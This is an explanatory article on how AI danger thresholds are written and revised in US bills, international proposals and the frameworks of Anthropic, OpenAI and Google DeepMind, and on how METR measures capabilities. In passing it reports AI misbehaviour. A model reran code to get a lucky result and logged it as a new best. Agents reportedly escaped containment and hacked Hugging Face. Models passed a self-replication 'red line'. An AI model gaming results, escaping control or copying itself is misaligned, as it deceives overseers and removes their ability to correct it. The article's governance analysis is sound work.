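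Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and Representative Lori Trahan, who co-led that version, has since revised it. The July text sets an absolute threshold of 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. But each large developer would choose its own "risk thresholds" for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, much as under the EU's code.

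Under the July bill, an under secretary of commerce would also review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The official would have to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking better algorithms into account. Suppose that in 2028 the official finds that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can help people make biological weapons. The bill's criteria would then justify a lower threshold, but the official would have to ask Congress for it. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but it also stops the official from correcting a threshold that is too high, which is the error that better algorithms mostly produce.

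The scope of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk can also change over time, because it covers help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon if that help "is not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information that people can already get in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same recipe. The phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit. Once anyone can download a model that coaches people through making a weapon, a developer could argue that this coaching is publicly available, so a second model that offers it adds no catastrophic risk. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" after "not publicly available" would rule out that argument.

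Independent verifiers would assess the largest developers using a standard that weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk and still pass. The verifiers would need a licence, which the government would have to revoke if new technology made their methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verifiers, defends this design in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

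The sponsors of the other two proposals describe what they cover in relative terms. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff said his MONITOR Act targets the "most advanced" AI development. Taken alone, that phrase raises the same difficulty as the EU's definition, because the virus model of 2026 would not be among the most advanced in 2028. "Most dangerous" would still describe it, but someone would have to check. This matters in a licensing system, because a developer that thinks its model is too ordinary to need approval will not apply.

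The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most discretion. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, said it was "built to adapt as the technology changes" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The limit would be relative to the company's own earlier models, so a competitor's progress would not affect it. Measuring that growth would require an agreed scale, because a model can improve quickly at mathematics and hardly at all at using a computer.

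Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a given ability would by then need about one-fifteenth as much compute.

### Counting the company's money instead

Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by using the developer's size as a criterion. A June 2026 proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

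Anthropic says the proposal covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but the criteria measure only compute and money. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. The proposal's 10^25 compute threshold is less vulnerable to efficiency gains than a 10^26 threshold would be. Six months later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, so the difference matters for Anthropic itself.

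The July FRONTIER Act classifies frontier developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A June draft bill had counted a frontier developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. The definition of "large" changed considerably within about two months, before Congress had voted on either version.

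These differences decide who is covered. All the companies below are imaginary.

| Developer | Covered under Anthropic's proposal? | "Large" under the July FRONTIER Act? | "Large" under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No, because it has no revenue | No |
| Earns $200 million a year, spends $500 million a year on AI, largest model 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | No |
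| Earns $600 million a year from AI, spends $300 million a year on it, largest model 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Earns $20 million a year, spends $80 million a year on AI, largest model 8 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

Whether a definition joins its tests with "or" or "and" can determine whether it covers a company with no revenue. A laboratory that sells nothing could spend billions on a dangerous model and stay outside the FRONTIER Act's large category until it began to earn money. Anthropic's spending test would cover it from the start.

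Company accounts make these tests fairly easy to apply, and a developer usually knows before it trains a model whether it will be in scope. Tests based on money also fit the view, which Ball and Ramakrishnan defend, that a law should regulate the organisation making the decisions. A large developer stays covered when it learns to train better models with less compute. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the July bill, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) in Ripon Advance. A university or a small startup would struggle to pay for audits that a company with billions in revenue can afford.

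The weakness of these rules is that money is a poor measure of danger. If the last company in the table trained the virus model, it would be too small for the main duties under every one of them. That case becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. A test based on total revenue can also cover a business with little involvement in AI, although Anthropic's version avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

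Anthropic has a stake in these rules. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a leaked draft bill the company had been circulating was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and shaped by business interests. The size test in the June proposal does not obviously serve the company's interests, since it would cover Anthropic and exempt many of its smaller competitors.

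### When a threshold is supposed to bring governments together

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each called for a US-led body that sets standards and restricts access to models it judges too dangerous.

Finland and Norway's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models envisages an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call has support from the European Commission and from signatories in 29 countries, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney.

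Bello objects that no such thresholds exist yet. Governments cannot act together on a threshold they have not jointly defined, and they may not find out that a model has crossed it. Even naming a threshold may not be enough, because tests can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" for copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. If an international institution had existed, it would have convened governments based on the first result but not the second.

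Secrecy makes this harder. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and many rules do not apply to those models. China's final 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, exempted unreleased systems that an earlier draft had covered.

The objection is strong against automatic restrictions but weaker against a meeting. An unnecessary meeting takes up a few days of governments' time, so they could accept a vaguer trigger for one than for a ban. International health law already describes a public health emergency of international concern in fairly general terms and lets the head of the World Health Organization declare one after hearing from a committee of experts. Governments could give someone similar authority over AI before they agree on exact thresholds. That person would still need access to unreleased models. Otherwise, they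 would learn that a model had crossed a threshold only when a company chose to disclose it.

### What happens when "advanced" means something else

By 2028, people may no longer call the best models of 2026 advanced. The table below includes two models from 2028. The first is the small company's virus model, which is cheap and well behind the frontier but as dangerous as ever. The second is a new model from one of the largest developers that poses a kind of danger nobody had thought of in 2026.

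| Definition written in 2026 | Old danger in a cheap model | New danger in a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: "can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus" | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered until lawmakers add the danger |
| Relative: "matches the most advanced models" | Not covered | Covered |
| Delegated: "any model that the agency finds dangerous" | Covered if the agency examines it and decides to act | Covered if the agency notices the danger |
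| Company size: "made by a developer with over $500 million in AI revenue" | Not covered | Covered |

Absolute and relative definitions fail in opposite cases. Delegating the definition to an agency could handle both, but this depends on the agency having enough staff and independence. The agency can also narrow what it considers "dangerous" without any vote. Anthropic's proposal lists ways to limit this discretion, such as letting the agency act only on specified violations or only through a court. Those limits would also slow its response to a danger that nobody had specified.

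The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill outside the three main proposals, combines several approaches. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, it would cover a model that meets any one of four tests: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10^26 training operations, or performance at levels that could pose serious risks. The cheap virus model would fail the three numerical tests. It could still qualify on performance, but somebody would have to decide what level of performance poses a serious risk. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission a year to write the rules.

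## How AI companies have reworded their danger thresholds

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice let developers decide how dangerous a model must be before stricter precautions apply, so one company's rewording can affect how well the public is protected. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a changelog. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

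Anthropic's policy began as a set of promises not to train or release models with certain dangerous abilities without matching safeguards, which the company grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to ordinary models. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic can change the policy without a regulator's approval. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

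### The replication trigger becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, which roughly means that a model could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. A model that reached it would automatically need stronger safeguards. In October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its newest model, Anthropic changed this threshold to a "checkpoint". According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the checkpoint when it can complete a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then begin further tests, and by that point it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place.

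Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at this level called for ASL-3. Results from later models give this view some support. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had passed the eight-hour mark on every task in a set of automated research tests, yet staff listed managing a week of loosely defined work among its weaknesses. Models would probably have reached a two-to-eight-hour threshold long before they could run themselves indefinitely.

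Anthropic changed which danger its policy addressed rather than raising the threshold for the same danger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum critique, pointed out that the new text had almost nothing on models that scheme or copy themselves out of the company's servers. The old policy had aimed to contain the model, while the new one aimed only to prevent its theft. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which suggests that containment deserved more attention.

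The same revision relaxed rules that Anthropic had just broken. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to show the required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for both changes, since short deadlines had led to rushed tests and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But it found these faults in the rules only after failing to follow them, which counts against it a little.

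### The promise to write the next tests in advance

In the original policy, Anthropic also promised that by the time it had built a model that needed one level of safeguards, it would have defined the tests for the next level. It dropped this promise in March 2025, shortly after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not "naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology.

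The March revision also made the list of thresholds longer, adding one for advanced weapons programmes and dividing the AI research threshold in two. But a longer list does not replace tests written in advance. If a company writes its tests before a model exists, it cannot adapt them to the model's results, and outsiders can later check whether it kept to them. In May 2025, two months after the revision, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without having to define the ASL-4 tests first.

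### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which covered models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy that had set the threshold, and the new version no longer included AI R&D-4.

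Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced an earlier threshold with one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the new threshold similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and believed that several of its past models would meet it. The timing looks bad because the company lowered the threshold when it was finding it hard to show that its models were below the old one, but the new threshold covers more models.

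Anthropic reduced the duties at the same time. Previously, a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had lowered the risks of misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, Anthropic describes its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk in regular Risk Reports. It also recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it will.

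In Anthropic's rewritten policy, each threshold has a list of measures that the company plans to take and a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic previously had to wait if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, but it may now go ahead if it explains the risks and why the benefits justify them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had done little. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable intelligence services, might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic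 said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, the day the reworded threshold took effect. In a later survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. So small a survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that if the old AI R&D-4 threshold had stayed in place, an honest panel might have disagreed within weeks about whether the model had crossed it.

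### Automated research, April and July 2026

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The danger is a feedback loop in which better models help build even better ones faster than anyone can check them. The company has worded this threshold in four different ways.

| In force from | What counts as a dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A year of progress equal to two years at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024 |
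| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year |
| April 2026 | Progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | Progress at twice that rate, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

In the 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that developers had increased training compute 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase, and that improvements after training were equivalent to another 3-fold increase. Multiplied together, these give about a 35-fold increase a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase, so an increase that large within a single year would cross the threshold.

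The April wording replaced this fixed historical rate with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a ninefold yearly baseline, at which doubled progress would be 81-fold. If the true baseline were that low, the April threshold would be easier to cross than the thousandfold one, but it would be harder to cross if progress without AI were faster than the 2018–2024 average.

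Anthropic also added that its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It explained that readers had found the February text unclear because "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling each researcher's productivity. The company said on its update page that the revision did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

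The wording mattered when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured its models' progress on an in-house version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale and found that the recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it divided the two periods. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold because it attributed the gains to causes other than AI-driven research, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked.

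That decision was defensible. The February text already referred to what a model could do for research, so Anthropic did not invent the question of whether AI caused the acceleration in April to exclude Mythos Preview. The company also published examples of the model's mistakes, including a case in which it reran identical code to get a lucky measurement and recorded the result as a new best. But outsiders cannot check the most important step, judging how much of the acceleration came from AI.

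The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic had been discussing whether to count steady overall progress that would have been much slower without AI. It decided not to, because the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. In the table below, a rate of 1 is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The cases are hypothetical, and AI accounts for the whole difference between the first two columns.

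| Rate expected without AI | Actual rate | Fast enough in April? | Fast enough in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |

Anthropic also changed the last condition. In April, it required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July it has required that this seem likely.

Anthropic's argument works for the last row if the aim is to notice an explosion, since overall progress isn't speeding up. It works less well if the aim is to protect the model. An AI that doubles the rate of research is worth stealing and well placed to sabotage its successors, even if a shortage of chips is holding back overall progress. If the shortage ended, progress could accelerate immediately, and Anthropic would have lost the warning that the April wording provided.

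Crossing this threshold still has consequences, which is no longer true of others. If a model crosses it and the public Risk Report leaves out important information, Anthropic must submit the full report to an outside reviewer. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Making the threshold harder to reach postpones both duties. In August, after the revision, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident in that rating, partly because its best tests had saturated.

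### Novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and Anthropic already applies the matching safeguards to its leading models. The higher one concerns new weapons, and Anthropic has rewritten it more than the lower one.

In March 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model could do this by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. Under Anthropic's more specific working definition, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed team.

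The February 2026 rewrite dropped the working definition. A model now crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. This set a high bar for harm but was vague about how much help counted as significant. For example, a chatbot that summarizes papers well might significantly help a team of biologists.

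Anthropic acknowledged the problem in April in its system card, or test report, for Mythos Preview. "Under a very literal reading" of the policy, it wrote, that model and many others already gave significant help because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic thought this reading missed the danger it was concerned about, which depended on whether a model provided something like continuous access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. It said it would probably revise the policy to match its intended meaning.

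The revision took effect on May 26, two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic printed the old and new thresholds side by side in that card, so readers can compare them clause by clause.

| Clause | February to May 2026 | From May 26, 2026 | Easier or harder to cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier | Much harder |
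| Who receives it | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Slightly easier, since a stronger team needs less from the model |
| Expertise replaced | None named | One of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Harder |
| Work covered | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process from design to deployment | Harder |
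| Novelty | In the heading only | In the definition itself | Slightly harder |
| Harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Point of comparison | None in the policy | What the team could do with the best AI of 2023 | Clearer, and harder for Anthropic to relax unnoticed |

The clauses move in both directions, so neither version covers every model that the other does. The following models are imaginary.

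| What the model can do | Over the February threshold? | Over the May threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a weapons team generally more productive | Yes, on a literal reading | No |
| Halves the time an expert team needs for a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but replaces nobody | Yes | No |
| Replaces the rare specialist for a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | No | Yes |
| Replaces the rare specialist for a new weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |

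Anthropic wanted to exclude the case in the first row, and rightly so, because a threshold that covers every useful chatbot cannot help a company decide which models need extra protection. The change in the third row improves safety, since a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 should obviously be enough to meet the threshold. The change in the second row is the serious loss, because the 2025 text explicitly included speeding up a dangerous project, which may matter as much as replacing a person on it.

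Anthropic called the change a clarification of its earlier intent and believed that its past reasons for placing models below the threshold would still apply. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. He found the new wording on automated research harder to understand but acceptable.

The May clarification could well have changed the result for Claude Mythos 5, the next major model, though it may not have done so for Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February wording. Under that wording, Anthropic could hardly have denied that the help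 was significant. It would have had to argue that the help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the model fell short, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence for this finding, pointed out that the finding depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these evaluations, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of how close the model came.

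### What protected the models anyway

The new wording left no model without protection. Mythos Preview had classifiers, programs that watch conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and controls on who could get an exemption from them. Anthropic considered these protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It released the model only to a small group of partners because of the model's hacking abilities, and said that the policy had not required this restriction. Opus 4.8 went on general release with the same kinds of classifiers and access controls, and Fable 5.1, the companion to Mythos 5.1, kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5.

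Under its February rewrite, if a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying paths to a weapon and share what it learns with policymakers. Much stronger measures, such as security that could stop even well-resourced attackers, are only recommendations for the industry. The rewrite had therefore reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold before Anthropic changed the threshold's wording in May.

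Protection also depends on whether safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August, in which contractors used its models without the blocking classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. During those eleven months, Anthropic described the classifiers as one of its main defences. The failure involved the lower threshold, whose wording hardly changed in 2026, and probably weakened protection more than the May revision did.

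### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The first version tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The second kept only the top two ratings and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and its instructions for model behaviour. It also moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracked only risks it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it can do serious damage slowly. But OpenAI wrote the criteria itself and then applied them to its own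 list of dangers.

OpenAI's weapons threshold changed in much the same way as Anthropic's. In 2023, a model was rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat or someone with basic training to create a threat. In 2025, the high rating covered only help for novices with known threats. Help for experts with new threats counted only at the critical level, and the threat had to be highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert develop a new but moderately dangerous weapon would have been rated high in 2023 but would have met neither level in 2025.

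OpenAI released its o3 model the day after publishing the new framework and found that the model did not reach the high level in any category. Three months later, as a precaution, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as if it had reached the high level in biology and added safeguards, so the new threshold had an effect. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its 2025 policy.

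Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The first version had separate biological thresholds for helping amateurs with known threats and helping experts with new ones. In February 2025, Google moved to a single weapons threshold based on help for actors with low resources, which it extended in September to those with medium resources. The first version also had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and sustain copies of itself. The revised framework had no direct equivalent, although Google added an approach to models that might deceive people or undermine human control. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger close to the one that OpenAI had removed from its own framework five months earlier.

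Google's threshold for research became less exact. In 2024, Google gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would meet the threshold. By September 2025, the threshold referred to AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates, without a number.

Within about seven months, all three companies had stopped treating autonomous replication as a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards. All three also narrowed or removed their thresholds for helping experts with new weapons. These similar changes are some evidence that the early texts were faulty, since specialists at each company may have found the same faults independently. The evidence is weaker because the companies also read each other's policies, compete for the same customers and were all approaching the old thresholds.

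### Can a company's own threshold be a floor?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the February rewrite, gives the fullest defence of these changes. The employee had always thought of the first policy as a draft and regretted that people came to see every loosening as dishonourable. The essay argues that a promise about future technology can turn out to require the wrong thing, and that staff may then spend months following its exact wording while more useful safety work waits.

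The essay also contains the best evidence against the old system. Under the 2025 policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, which would have been extremely damaging to the company. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. The author did not think the company had made an unreasonable call, but argued that reporting risks honestly would be easier once a finding no longer had such severe consequences.

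This is a good argument for separating the measurement from the penalty, but it also concedes the critics' main point. If a company is under great pressure to find that its model is below a threshold, it is under the same pressure to rewrite the threshold. Critics want tightly binding promises because flexible wording leaves more room for motivated reasoning. A minimum standard is useful only if it holds when a company wants to go below it, and each of these companies can lower its own. The essay accepts that companies could use flexibility to do nothing instead of the right thing, and it relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and embarrass the worst.

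GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, takes a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep, but it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also notes that Risk Reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

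Legislation offers limited protection against such changes, because a developer covered by SB 53 can change its safety framework without anyone's approval. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The May revision therefore changed Anthropic's voluntary promises, which were stricter and more detailed, but did not by itself change the company's legal duties to California.

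### Correction or exclusion?

As with the earlier examples of chess and the Turing test, a revision is more likely to be a correction if the company stated its objection to the old threshold before a model reached it, and if the new text specifies what would meet the revised one.

The change to the replication checkpoint was fairly good in its timing and precision. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic made it before any of its models had met the old trigger, and the two-to-eight-hour standard was specific enough for later models to pass. The change addressed the danger itself less well, because the new policy named no level of replication that would require stronger safeguards.

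Anthropic's rewording of the novel-weapons threshold was partly a correction, though its timing makes it look like an excuse. The company announced its objection to "significantly help" only after Mythos Preview had met a literal reading of it. But it had set a similarly demanding standard in March 2025, when it asked whether a model could bring junior biologists close to the level of a world-class team, so the higher standard of help predates the model that benefited from it. The May text also states what would count next, and its lower standard of harm would cover some models that the February text missed.

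Dropping acceleration fails the same test. Anthropic had listed faster work as a separate danger in 2025, and the phrase "significantly help" still covered it in February. In May, Anthropic removed it without explaining why a model that greatly speeds up an expert team is safe enough to leave out. The company then reported that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift such teams and still placed it below the threshold. There is no evidence in the public documents that Anthropic removed acceleration to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, and the company kept strong safeguards.

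The July change to the automated research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic gave a clear reason for it and described a case that would no longer count, and it had not yet announced any model that fitted that case. But nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so an outsider who suspected that a model had met the April threshold but not the July one would have to rely on Anthropic's own estimate.

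## When tests can no longer show whether a threshold has been crossed

Readers can compare Anthropic's old wording with the new, but a threshold can also move while its text stays the same. The wording has no effect until somebody tests a model against it, so changing the test can move the threshold, just as a town council would change a horsepower limit by measuring power at the wheels instead of the engine.

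### From a written threshold to a verdict

Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that "can do a week of an AI researcher's work without help". An evaluator has to decide whether a given model meets that description.

| Step | What the evaluator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | What the words cover | "A week of an AI researcher's work" |
| Test | Which tasks stand in for that work | 200 programming tasks that a computer can mark |
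| Score | How many attempts to allow, with which tools, and how to treat cheating | 62% |
| Cut-off | Which score is high enough | 50% |
| Verdict | What to do about remaining doubt | Crossed |

Another evaluator could read the law correctly and still reach the opposite verdict, because the same model might score 10% on tasks that involved choosing which experiments were worth running. Evaluators also choose the cut-off, since the law doesn't say whether a model "can" do something it manages half the time.

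Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer registers improvement. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for someone who weighs 160 and someone who weighs 250. The scale still works for a rule about people over 120 kilograms, but not for a rule about people over 200. Saturation is therefore most harmful when passing the test is much easier than doing what the threshold describes.

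### METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR measures the work a model can do by how long that work takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to this formula:

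probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. A model with an 8-hour horizon and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. The horizon also doesn't show that the model can do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people METR times are new to the project.

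METR can find where a model's success rate falls to half only if it has enough tasks that are hard for that model. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates changed somewhat, but mostly within the old margins of error. By February, METR (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

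Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the reason for the warning. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so solving three of them instead of two moves a model from below half to above half. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The imaginary law's threshold of a week of work, about 40 hours, falls within that interval, so this result could not settle whether the model had crossed it.

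The choice of method also matters more when few tasks are hard enough. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its analysis had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 16 hours could reflect a true horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Their doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which is what a regulator has to decide.

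Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The results include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish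 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

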